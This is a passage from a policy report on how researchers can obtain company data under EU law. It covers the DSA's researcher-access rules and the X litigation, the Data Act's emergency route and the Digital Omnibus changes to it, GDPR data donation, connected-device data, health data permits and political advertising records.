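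Researchers have a fairly strong argument against such bans under the DSA. Under its preamble, platforms should not prevent eligible researchers from using public data to study systemic risks. In its *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* (2025, available in English), Berlin Regional Court II read Article 40(12) mainly as a ban on obstructing researchers, and only secondarily as a duty to hand over data. The court noted that the original proposal only barred platforms from obstructing researchers, and that the duty to provide data was added later. On this reading, a contract that forbids an eligible researcher to scrape looks like an obstruction.

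Platforms could argue that bans on scraping help protect users from people who collect profiles for fraud or harassment, and that offering a working interface meets their duty to provide access. The Berlin judges were deciding where the case could be heard, so their remarks do not settle whether researchers may scrape. For now, the argument for scraping is strongest where the official interface fails, because the company then cannot easily claim to have provided access another way.

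In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promises that its contract terms will no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. The plan applies only to X, and changing the terms does not oblige the company to switch off technical defences that block automated visitors. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms could let approved researchers through by recognising their internet addresses or giving them special accounts. Researchers who scrape must still comply with the GDPR and with copyright law, which has exceptions for text and data mining.

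### How often do applications succeed?

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German institute that studies digital society, runs a DSA 40 Collaboratory that tracks researchers' applications and their outcomes. In the September 2026 talk that Bruns took notes on, Weller said the Collaboratory had recorded many unsuccessful or pending applications under Article 40 and few successes. She also said that the procedures for public data differ greatly between companies, and that the companies are not always responsive.

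*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of the requests it received. The three writers work for the organisations that sued X, but the figure comes from the Commission's investigation. It seems unlikely that the rate was low because most applications were bad, since the Commission concluded that X itself had broken the law.

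### What has the Commission done?

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first penalty under the DSA. The fine was for blue checkmarks that could mislead users, an inadequate archive of advertisements and the failure to give researchers proper access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission objected to X's restrictive rules on who was eligible for data access. This objection matters beyond X because other companies also write their own rules on who counts as a researcher.

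X then had to propose remedies. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company will screen applications faster, provide the data free of charge and change its terms on scraping. It has six months from 16 July 2026 to make these changes, and must then submit an independent audit of them. The Board for Digital Services, in which the national coordinators sit, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted the plan anyway but clarified several points that X must consider.

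As of early December 2026, it is therefore too soon to tell whether X has changed its practice. X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, as ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports. If X wins, the action plan may lose its legal basis.

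The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both companies were denying researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond to these findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

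Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, according to PYMNTS. Seventeen days after the findings, it lowered its follower threshold from 1,000 to 100. The timing suggests that the investigation may have contributed, although Meta had already lowered the threshold once. TikTok gave the Commission binding commitments in December 2025, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* describes them as covering its advertisement archive. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry, *European Commission investigation into TikTok's compliance with Digital Services Act*, lists the case on researchers' access as under investigation.

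In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, including access to public data for researchers, and made them binding. A settlement like this can help researchers sooner than a fine that the company contests for years, provided that somebody checks whether the company keeps its commitments.

### Can researchers take a platform to court?

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, has sued X twice for access to public data. Both times it asked for an interim order, a provisional decision for cases that cannot wait for a full trial. The courts disagreed on whether they could hear such a case.

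| Date | Court | Could it hear the case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Berlin Regional Court II | Yes | X must give access until 25 February |
| 13 May 2025 | Berlin Regional Court II | Yes | Order revoked because the case was not urgent |
| 23 December 2025 | Berlin Regional Court II | No | New application dismissed |
| 17 February 2026 | Berlin Court of Appeal | Yes | X must give access until 30 June |

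#### The first case

DRI applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before elections. X asked for more information twice, then promised in July to review the application. In November DRI asked whether X had rejected it, and X confirmed a week later that it had. Over the next two months, an X employee who could not comment on the refusal twice contacted DRI to ask whether his government affairs team could support DRI's activities on the platform during the German election campaign.

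DRI filed a new application in January 2025, limited to the German election of 23 February, and went to court on 4 February. The court granted an interim order two days later without a hearing. X objected, and in May the court revoked the order because DRI had waited too long after the first refusal for its case to count as urgent. German courts usually expect applicants for interim orders to act within a month or two. heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that DRI had to pay the costs and that X did not have to hand over any data in this case.

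The judgment still helped researchers, because the court held that it could hear a claim against a company based in Ireland. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is based, but a victim of a wrongful act may also sue where the harm occurs. The judges treated the refusal of data as such an act, and located the harm in Berlin because the research took place there. They also relied on Article 54 of the DSA, which lets users of a service claim compensation when a company breaks its duties. They reasoned that researchers who want information from a platform are users too, and that the compensation could be the access itself.

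The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which supported the lawsuit, translated this reasoning for researchers in other countries in *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025). Holznagel (2025), a judge at the Berlin Court of Appeal, had already commented on the first order. He thought the court's approach improved people's chances of suing in their home country, but that it might be better for the legislator to allow such suits expressly, as the GDPR does.

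#### The second case

DRI was quicker the next time. In November 2025 it asked X for data on the Hungarian election of April 2026. X refused in December, and DRI went to court five days later. A different judge at the Regional Court dismissed the application because she thought German courts lacked jurisdiction. The Court of Appeal overruled her and ordered X to provide data through its interface without a quota. The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* reports that the ruling took immediate effect.

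The Court of Appeal also rejected several arguments that other platforms might use. X claimed that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The single judge who decided the appeal found that organisations can qualify as researchers even if they have political aims. The judge accepted that searching for coordinated fake accounts and foreign manipulation concerned a systemic risk, and that requesting six months of data around an election was proportionate. The judge also thought that a researcher should normally need to apply only a few weeks before access begins. This gives "without undue delay" some practical meaning, though a court in another case might allow a company longer.

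Elon Musk, whose company owns X, responded to the ruling: "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." DRI needed data on the posts themselves to find out which posts about the Hungarian election spread, how far, and which accounts promoted them, because the code does not contain that information.

#### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling shows that researchers can sue a platform directly and win, at least in an interim case in Berlin. It does not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. The judge declined X's request to refer the legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice because the matter was urgent and a full trial remained possible. As Alvarado Rincón and colleagues acknowledge, the case also did not settle which data count as public or what researchers can do if the data they receive are incomplete or wrong.

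Another German appeal court soon took a similar view of private lawsuits. In *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), a March judgment on feed settings and reporting procedures, OLG Bamberg held that public supervision of the DSA does not stop a consumer association from suing. But as of October 2026, when Peers updated his summary of the case law, the EU courts had not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. Until they do, a researcher in another member state could make the same argument as DRI and lose.

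A researcher who cannot sue at home may have to go to Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their European headquarters. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most researchers, because litigation there is expensive and the loser can face a large bill. They also describe risks outside court. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the names of European disinformation researchers, some of them associated with DRI, and the US government has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. These actions give some grounds for the fear of repercussions that researchers reported to the Irish regulator.

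## When can researchers receive company data through a public authority?

Under Chapter V of the Data Act (Articles 14 to 22), a public authority can demand company data if it shows an exceptional need for the data, and it may then share the data with researchers. Researchers cannot make such a demand themselves. Chapter V has applied since 12 September 2025 and works best for disasters and other officially declared emergencies. The Digital Omnibus would limit it to emergencies and recovery from them.

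### Who may ask, and for which data

The European Union gives the power to request company data to national, regional and local authorities, other bodies governed by public law, the Commission, the European Central Bank, and the EU's other bodies and agencies. They may use this power only to carry out their statutory duties. Each request must go to a particular company, and the authority must justify its choice.

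Some researchers work for a public authority themselves. According to the Data Act's preamble, research organisations can be public sector bodies, so a national health institute with a legal duty to track epidemics could probably request company data in its own name. This would be much harder for a state university, because its general mission to do research is hardly a duty to respond to emergencies. Outside emergencies, the Act requires the authority to have a specific task that the law explicitly assigns to it.

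Under Article 1, Chapter V of the Act covers all kinds of data that private companies hold, with an emphasis on non-personal data. An authority can therefore ask for a mobile operator's movement statistics, a supermarket's stock figures or, in principle, a chatbot company's usage logs. Summaries of the Act sometimes describe this data too narrowly. *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, presents Chapter V as a right of access to data from connected products and related services, but that limit belongs to Chapter II, on the rights of device owners.

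### The two grounds for a request

Under the Act, an exceptional need is either a public emergency or a task in the public interest that the authority cannot fulfil without the data.

| | Public emergency | Other task in the public interest |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | It needs the data to respond to the emergency and cannot get them another way in time and under equivalent conditions | The lack of specific data prevents it from fulfilling a task explicitly provided for by law, and it has exhausted all other means |
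| Personal data | Only if non-personal data are not enough | Never |
| Company's deadline to object | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| Payment | None, though small companies may claim compensation | Costs plus a reasonable margin |
| Small companies | Must provide the data | Exempt |

A public emergency is an exceptional situation, limited in time, that harms the population of the EU or of all or part of a member state. Examples include epidemics, natural disasters and major cybersecurity incidents. The situation must threaten serious and lasting damage to living conditions or to economic or financial stability, or an immediate and substantial loss of economic assets. A competent authority must also have officially determined or declared the emergency under EU or national law, so a researcher's evidence of a disaster is not enough to trigger the duty to share data.

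The Act's examples of the second ground are producing official statistics and mitigating or recovering from an emergency. The authority must first try every other way of getting the data, including buying it at market rates, relying on existing reporting duties, and considering whether new legislation could secure it in time. If national law forbids a statistical office to buy the data, the office does not have to try, and the company receives no compensation.

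Whichever ground the authority relies on, a company may refuse a request or ask for changes if it does not control the data, if the request does not meet the Act's conditions, or if another authority has already asked for the data for the same purpose and has not confirmed that it has since erased them. If the company and the authority cannot agree, the case goes to the competent authority in the company's country. An authority that wants data from a company in another member state must first notify the competent authority there, which examines the request and can reject it.

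### How the data reach researchers

Article 21 lets an authority share the data with individuals or organisations for scientific research or analysis that is compatible with the purpose of the original request. The recipients must work on a not-for-profit basis or under a recognised public-interest mission. According to the preamble, sharing should be necessary for work that the authority cannot do itself.

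The authority does not have to share anything, and the Data Act gives researchers no way to challenge a refusal. The authority also chooses the question and specifies the data, as a vetted researcher would under the DSA, so the data may not suit a researcher's own question. Researchers may have more influence if they approach the authority before it requests the data, because the request must name the third parties with which it expects to share them.

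An authority can also delegate technical inspections or other functions to a third party through a publicly available agreement, and share the data needed for that work. For example, a university that regularly models floods for a civil protection agency could sign such an agreement before the next flood.

Before sharing data for research, the authority must tell the company who will receive them, for what purpose, for how long and how they will be protected. A company that disagrees can complain to the competent authority in its country. Researchers take on the authority's duties to keep the data secure, protect trade secrets and use the data only for compatible purposes. They may keep the data for up to six months after the authority erases its own copy. They can publish findings but cannot put the data in an open archive.

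### An example: phone data after a flood

Suppose a river floods a valley and the regional government declares a disaster. The civil protection agency needs to know where people have gone and which roads they are using, but many of its traffic counters are under water. A mobile operator has this information but will not share it voluntarily.

On Monday the agency sends the operator a written request for hourly counts of phones moving between districts, starting two days before the flood. The agency explains why it needs the counts, cites the law that makes it responsible for evacuations, sets a deadline and names a university's transport department as an expected recipient. It also sends the request to the national data coordinator, the authority that oversees the Data Act in that country. The coordinator publishes the request online unless publication would endanger public security.

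The operator has until the following Monday to object, assuming there are no public holidays. If it does not object, it must provide the counts without undue delay and free of charge, although it can ask for a public acknowledgement. Counts of large groups are not personal data. If the agency wanted the paths of individual phones, for example to find missing people, it would have to show that counts were not enough, ask for pseudonymised records and notify the data protection authority.

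The agency then gives the counts to the university, which works out where traffic stopped and how long each district took to empty. This analysis clearly serves the original purpose. A study of how to evacuate the valley next time would probably also be compatible with that purpose, but a study of where residents shop would not.

If the agency erases its copy on 30 September, the researchers may keep theirs until 30 March. That is enough time for a report to the agency, but perhaps not for an academic article. If a journal reviewer asks for a new analysis in May, the researchers will no longer have the data to do it, unless the operator has agreed to a longer period.

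The date of the request also affects which ground the agency can use. If it first asks in November, when the emergency is over, it has to use the second ground. It can then obtain only non-personal data, must exhaust other means first and may have to pay. The operator has 30 working days to object instead of five.

### Why a slow harm from an AI system would not qualify

The medical team from the earlier sections might be studying a chatbot that is too small for the DSA's special rules. The team suspects that people who describe symptoms to the chatbot see a doctor later than they otherwise would, and that over several years this leads to later cancer diagnoses. The company's logs would help test this, and Article 1 does not exclude them.

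The team would first have to persuade a health authority to make the request. The authority could not rely on a public emergency, because no one has declared one. Even a very serious harm can lack the features the definition requires. Delayed diagnoses, for example, accumulate gradually, have no clear beginning and may appear only in the cancer statistics years later.

The second ground looks more promising, but the law would have to give the authority a specific task, such as monitoring late diagnoses. A general responsibility for public health might not be enough. The authority could request only non-personal data, so it could not obtain patients' conversations. The company might be able to provide weekly counts of questions about a symptom, such as a lump. These would show how often people asked about it, but not what the chatbot told them or whether they then saw a doctor.

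The duty to exhaust other means also makes it harder to request data about slow harms. If a harm develops over ten years, a company can argue that parliament has time to pass a law that would secure the data. Evidence that the problem is long-lasting could therefore weaken the request, even though it would normally strengthen the case for studying the problem.

The second ground does not apply if the chatbot's developer is a small company, with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. An authority also cannot use Chapter V to investigate whether the developer has committed an offence, and must rely on its other legal powers for that.

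By contrast, if attackers used an AI system to suddenly disable hospitals across a country and the government declared an emergency, an authority could request the developer's records of the attack and share them with university security researchers. The researchers could not have used this route a year earlier to find out whether the system made such an attack likely.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

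The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) would replace Articles 14 and 15 of the Data Act with a new Article 15a, which covers only public emergencies. Under the Commission's version, an authority could request data to respond to an emergency, help mitigate one or recover from one, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus package major changes to the Data Act proposed*.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, keeps this approach with some changes. It removes "mitigating" on the ground that "responding" already covers it. It also specifies that authorities can respond only to an ongoing emergency that has been officially determined or declared, and that recovery begins after the emergency officially ends. An authority that expects a disaster would therefore have to wait for the official determination or declaration.

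| Text | Responding to an emergency | Mitigating one | Recovering from one | Other public tasks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Yes | Yes, as a last resort | Yes, as a last resort | Yes, as a last resort | In force |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Under negotiation |
| Council's draft, June 2026 | Yes | Only as part of responding | Yes | No | Replaced by the position agreed in October |
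| Parliament's position | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Expected in February 2027 |

Official statistics would remain a valid purpose only in relation to a public emergency. The rules on sharing data with researchers would stay almost the same. For example, a health authority could still pass on data it obtained during an epidemic, but it could no longer obtain company data under this chapter for a study of obesity.

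The Omnibus would make access easier in one respect, because Article 15a does not repeat the duty to exhaust all other means before requesting data for recovery. In the flood example, the agency could ask the operator in November without first trying to buy the counts or waiting for new legislation. It would still have to pay the operator's costs and a margin. The easier access could benefit researchers who study how communities recover from disasters.

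A separate part of the package could affect which data count as non-personal. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to change the GDPR's definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data could fall outside it, but that the member states decided to keep the current definition. The change might have let authorities request some pseudonymised records for recovery work. Under the current definition, they will more often have to use anonymous or aggregated data.

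### How far has the proposal got?

As of early December 2026, the Omnibus's changes to the Data Act are not law. Chapter V applies in its original form, so an authority can still use the non-emergency ground. The Omnibus's separate part on the AI Act has been in force since July, which can make the whole package look further along than it is.

The Commission presented the proposal on 19 November 2025. Negotiators in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, discussed five compromise texts between January and June 2026. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech association AAVIT, reports that the governments planned to agree on a position at the end of June, but the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time.

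They reached agreement on 21 October. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, but mostly describes disputes about cookies and personal data. The October position may differ in places from the June draft.

Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin once Parliament has a position. Any line of the text may still change before they agree, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes. In March 2026 the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of the year, but that is no longer realistic for this one.

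### Is there a good case for limiting access to emergencies?

The Commission's main argument for deleting the non-emergency ground is legal certainty. In its answers to member states, it calls the ground "uncertain" and says that deleting it would simplify the process. In a leaked draft of the proposal, the Commission warned that the wide scope of authorities' access could create legal ambiguity. Bird & Bird agree, and describe the existing duty as "uncomfortably vague".

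The Data Act's preamble describes exceptional needs as unforeseeable and limited in time, unlike planned or periodic needs. Yet the Act gives official statistics as an example of an exceptional need, and statistical offices plan much of their work well in advance. A supermarket chain asked for its monthly sales could reasonably question whether the need was exceptional.

The Commission could have clarified the ground instead of proposing to delete it. The Data Act already requires the Commission to write a model template for requests, which would help authorities explain their need for data and help companies check it. The Omnibus would delete that duty too. In its comments on the proposal, Czechia asks for the duty to be restored. That seems sensible whichever grounds survive, because an authority responding to an emergency such as a flood would also benefit from a template.

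The second argument is that the change would reduce the burden on companies. The Council of the EU refers in its June draft to technical, administrative and legal challenges that businesses faced under the existing rules. But the Data Act already limits the burden of non-emergency requests by exempting small companies and letting others charge their costs plus a margin. Companies that are not exempt would still need lawyers and engineers to handle each request.

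There was also very little time to measure it, because the Commission proposed the change 68 days after the Data Act began to apply. A company that received a non-emergency request on the first day would have had about six weeks of that period to decide whether to object. The case for deletion must therefore have relied mostly on what businesses expected to happen.

Critics object that the proposal would take away access that was already very limited. Wyber, who works for an international federation of libraries, considers the original rules far from ideal for researchers because they require an exceptional need and make researchers get the data through the government. He also finds the Commission's wider data policy contradictory because it would make research results more accessible to businesses while restricting researchers' access to business data.

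EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, opposes the Omnibus as a whole. It argues that the package is more than a technical clean-up and shifts power under the guise of simplification. The governments' reasoning gives this argument some support. In June the Council's presidency rejected some amendments because, according to a presidency note, many of them would have reopened the substance of the Data Act and related laws. Deleting one of the two grounds on which authorities can demand data, as the Omnibus proposes, also changes that substance.

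Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* argues that the duty to exhaust all other means was already a large barrier to routine government access. The non-emergency ground therefore posed less risk to companies, and offered less to researchers, than its wording might suggest.

### Did the non-emergency ground ever help researchers?

It is unclear whether any authority has used the non-emergency ground, let alone shared the resulting data with researchers. Requests should be easy to trace, because data coordinators must publish them online unless doing so would endanger public security. Wyber cites no study that relied on the ground, and the Council's June draft cites no request that overburdened a company.

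Researchers could receive company data through an authority only if the authority had a suitable task in law, had exhausted the alternatives, paid the company and then decided to share the data. The data would also have to be non-personal, and the research would have to fit the purpose of the request. Few projects would meet all these conditions. Researchers would lose a possible source of data, as critics say, but there is little sign that they have been using it.

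Researchers may have had more to gain indirectly. For example, if a statistical office used a supermarket chain's sales data to improve its published inflation figures, economists could use those figures without seeing the chain's data.

The deletion would matter most for problems that develop slowly and that researchers can study without personal data. Suppose a national health institute has a legal duty to monitor antibiotic resistance and needs a pharmacy chain's antibiotic sales by district. If the chain refuses to sell the figures and the institute can't get them in time under another law, it can currently demand them and share them with a university. Under the Omnibus, the institute would have to persuade the chain or ask parliament for a new law.

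## What can researchers obtain through users, device owners and health data bodies?

Researchers can obtain some company data without applying to a platform regulator or waiting for an emergency. Users can donate data they have obtained under the GDPR, owners of connected devices can have their data sent to a research team, and sellers of political advertising must answer certain requests for information. From March 2029, national health data bodies will issue permits for research on health data. Some of these rights apply to companies too small for the DSA's special rules, but each covers only volunteers' data or only one kind of data.

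### Data donation

In data donation, people ask a company for their own data and give researchers a copy. They can request the data under two GDPR rights. Article 15, the right of access, entitles them to a copy of all the personal data a company processes about them. Article 20, the right to data portability, entitles them to a machine-readable copy of the data they provided, and to have the company send it directly to another organisation if this is technically feasible.

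Direct transfer under the right to data portability would be convenient for researchers, but that right doesn't cover what the company has inferred about a person. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as data the user provided. The right of access is therefore a safer basis for studying chatbots.

The research team recruits volunteers, explains the risks and obtains their consent. The volunteers then request their data, often with an export button in their account settings. The company must reply within a month, or within three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge a fee. The volunteers upload the file to the team's website, and the team removes names and other identifying details before analysing the data.

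*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this method to study how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. The study recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each user needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants had to donate their conversations, but other data was optional.

According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which draws on the same collection, the files contain the users' messages, ChatGPT's answers, the time of each message and the model that answered. They also show when ChatGPT stored a "memory", a note about the user that it can use in later conversations. The researchers traced these notes to the messages that triggered them. They could not have done this by putting test questions to a new account, which has no history.

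Donated chat histories would show the medical team from the earlier sections how real patients talk to the chatbot, but not how the company trained the model or what the chatbot told users who didn't donate their histories.

#### How many people donate?

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives response rates for two rounds of data donation. In winter 2026, the researchers recruited 2,884 Prolific users in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 767 (27%) donated their chat history. The researchers later asked these donors for their Prolific records as well, and 425 (55%) took part, which left about one in seven of the original participants in the final dataset.

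In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), a study of how Instagram, TikTok and YouTube handle access requests, nearly 72% of 400 people surveyed already knew about the right of access. The rate would probably be lower among the general public, because these participants had all completed more than ten Prolific studies. A fifth gave participation in research as a reason for having requested their data. Data donation may rely heavily on people who often take part in studies.

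A low response rate does the most harm when the people who refuse differ from those who agree. Suppose the medical team invites 2,000 chatbot users, of whom 200 have had an alarming conversation about their health. If 10% of these 200 donate their chat histories and 30% of the other 1,800 do, the team receives 560 histories, of which 20 contain an alarming conversation. The team would find a rate of 3.6% when the true rate is 10%. It could not detect the error from the donated histories, and recruiting more people in the same way would not correct it.

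Data donation can also work outside the EU. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria used OpenAI's export function and donated 202,590 conversations. The GDPR matters most when a company offers no export function or leaves data out of the export, because users in the EU can then complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

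#### What access requests reveal about automated decisions

The right of access entitles people to a copy of their data. If a company makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects someone, that person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

Six Uber drivers used the right of access to find out how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings, as Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. In 2023, in this case and a similar one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems. In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown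 that a human had meaningfully reviewed the decision.

These cases show that the GDPR can force a company to explain part of an AI system. But the explanation concerns decisions about the person who asks, and the drivers had to sue to get one. The right would help the medical team less, because a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose is giving advice, which usually isn't a decision about the patient in the legal sense.

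### How would the Digital Omnibus restrict access requests?

Companies can already refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission's proposal, which is still under negotiation, would also let them do so when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as an article on Mondaq explains. A company could argue that this describes data donors, who want to help a study and may have no complaint about how the company treats their data. The proposal's preamble would also count "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive. That could be a problem for donors, since researchers usually want their whole history.

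The effect depends largely on what counts as abuse. The Mondaq article calls the practical impact speculative and notes that the company would still have to show abuse, though only to a "reasonable level". The preamble's examples involve people who want to extract money from a company or harm it, which research volunteers are not trying to do. EDRi reads the proposal as broader and warns that companies could refuse or delay a request on the grounds that the request does not exclusively concern data protection.

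Turki describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to test the effect of the proposed changes for the European Trade Union Institute. They applied the changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or seek legal help to obtain information their employer already holds. Their conclusion is an informed prediction about how companies and courts would behave, but it gives some idea of what researchers' volunteers could face.

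The Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, has since ruled on abusive requests under the existing law. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerned a man who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and requested his data 13 days later. The court held that a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. This applies even to a person's first request, but the company must prove the abusive intent, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes. The Council of the EU moved closer to this test in its June draft, which would require the company to demonstrate "an abusive intention".

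Most data donation would probably still be possible under the Council's wording. But a company that dislikes a study could refuse several hundred volunteers' requests at once, and each volunteer would have to contest the refusal separately. Few people would go to court over their chat history, and the study's funding might run out before a regulator dealt with the complaints.

### Data from connected devices

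Under Articles 4 and 5 of the Data Act, people who own or rent a connected product can obtain the data it generates or have the data holder send that data to a third party, such as a research team. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where this is relevant and technically feasible.

Suppose the medical team wants to study a wearable glucose monitor that warns patients before their blood sugar drops. A patient agrees with the team on how it may use the data, then asks the manufacturer to send the data to the university. The manufacturer must do so without undue delay and at the same quality it has itself. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must also send the data continuously and in real time, whereas a donated chat history only runs up to the day the user exports it.

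The patient pays nothing. The manufacturer may charge the university, but if the university is an independent not-for-profit research organisation, the charge may not exceed the direct cost of providing the data. The team may use the data only for the purposes it agreed with the patient, and must erase them once it no longer needs them for those purposes.

According to the Data Act's preamble, this right does not cover information that the company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. The team would receive the glucose readings but might not receive the predictions that triggered the warnings. Without those predictions, it could not tell how often the system was wrong. The team could obtain some of the missing information by asking patients to request the predictions under the GDPR, since a prediction about an identifiable patient is personal data. Patients could also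 keep a record of the warnings they saw.

The right is narrower still for chatbots. If a driver talks to a car's voice assistant, the Data Act covers the data from a request to turn up the heating, but not from a question about how many aspirin to take. The duty to share data also generally does not apply to products made by small companies, including some start-ups whose devices may have had the least outside testing.

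### Health data permits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space. It gives patients easier access to their own records and lets others use health data for purposes including research, policy-making and official statistics, as the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* summarises. Each member state must set up at least one health data access body, which decides on applications to use the data.

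The regulation's general provisions apply from 26 March 2027, and other obligations follow in March 2029 and March 2031, according to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025). Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029.

| Start date | Data available for research |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2029 | Electronic health records, dispensed medicines and reimbursement claims, data from medical devices and wellness apps, disease and death registries, biobanks |
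| 26 March 2031 | Genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts and health surveys, social and environmental factors that affect health |

The duty to supply these data covers both public hospitals and companies. Private clinics, medical device makers, wellness app developers and drug companies that run clinical trials may have to provide data. Companies with fewer than ten staff are generally exempt.

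#### How a permit will work

A research team will look for suitable datasets in a public catalogue, then apply to a health data access body, explaining what data it needs and why. The body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. If it grants a permit, it requests the data from the data holders, who normally have three months to supply it. The team then analyses the data in a secure processing environment and can take out only anonymous results.

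This procedure can be used without the emergency that a public authority's request under the Data Act requires. Patients also don't have to volunteer their data, as they would in a study based on donations, though they can opt out. The team could therefore look at when patients in a whole region received their diagnoses to study the slow harm from the previous section, in which people see a doctor later than they should.

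#### Can researchers use the data to test AI systems?

The regulation expressly permits using the data to train, test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems, as part of health research that aims to benefit patients or other end users. It prohibits other uses, such as marketing and making decisions that would harm the people the data describes. TEHDAS2, a project that prepares for the health data space, has written a non-binding guideline to help the access bodies distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones.

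The medical team could use thousands of real cases to check whether a chatbot recognises the early signs of a disease. But the records must stay in the secure environment, so the team could not send them to a company's servers as questions. It would need a model that can run inside the environment, such as one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. For a closed model, the team would probably need the company's cooperation, because the regulation gives access to the records but not to the model.

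It is also doubtful that the team could get chatbot logs this way. The regulation covers developers of wellness apps and of products and services intended for the health sector. The maker of an app sold as a symptom checker may well have to supply data, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot probably would not, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Without the logs, the team would know when patients received a diagnosis but not which of them had consulted the chatbot first.

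### Political advertising data

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires companies that provide political advertising services to keep records and share information from them on request. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. In a chapter on researchers' access, van Drunen notes that the regulation contains the first definition of political advertising in EU law. He writes that researchers can get data from public libraries of advertisements and through individual requests.

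Under Article 17, a team that studies an election can write directly to the company that prepared, placed or published an advertisement and ask who paid for it, how much they paid and where the money came from. The right belongs to civil society organisations, journalists, election observers, political actors and researchers vetted under Article 40 of the DSA.

University researchers probably could not use the right yet, because the reference to the DSA requires them to be vetted and no regulator appears to have approved a vetted researcher. A charity or a journalist could use it, so the simplest solution for now may be for universities to work with an organisation that qualifies.

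Google and Meta announced before the rules took full effect that they would stop selling political advertising in the EU, so there should be few new declared political advertisements to ask them about. Undeclared ones may still appear on their services, but a right to see a company's records of political advertising helps little with advertisements it never recorded as political.

For an AI auditor, these data mainly show who tried to influence voters and what they spent. The notices on targeted advertisements must also state whether an AI system helped to target or deliver them, but a researcher would need the platform's delivery data to test whether that system favoured one party.

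### Why these routes cannot show how common a problem is

All of these routes give researchers a partial view of a company's data. Donated histories and device readings come from people who chose to share them. Health permits and political advertising requests depend less on volunteers, but each covers only one sector.

Partial data can still prove that a chatbot gave a particular answer at least once. If an authentic chat history shows the chatbot giving a lethal dose, the company cannot dismiss it as an artificial test. The team could also search other donated histories for similar answers and find out what kinds of questions lead to them.

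Estimating how many patients received such an answer is much harder. Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as older people. The team would need to know the age and habits of the chatbot's users, and usually only the company has reliable figures. Even with those figures, weighting by age would not help if people of every age withheld their most worrying conversations. The team would need a random sample of the company's logs, which it could get only as vetted researchers under the DSA or with the company's consent.

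## Who counts as a non-commercial or public-interest researcher?

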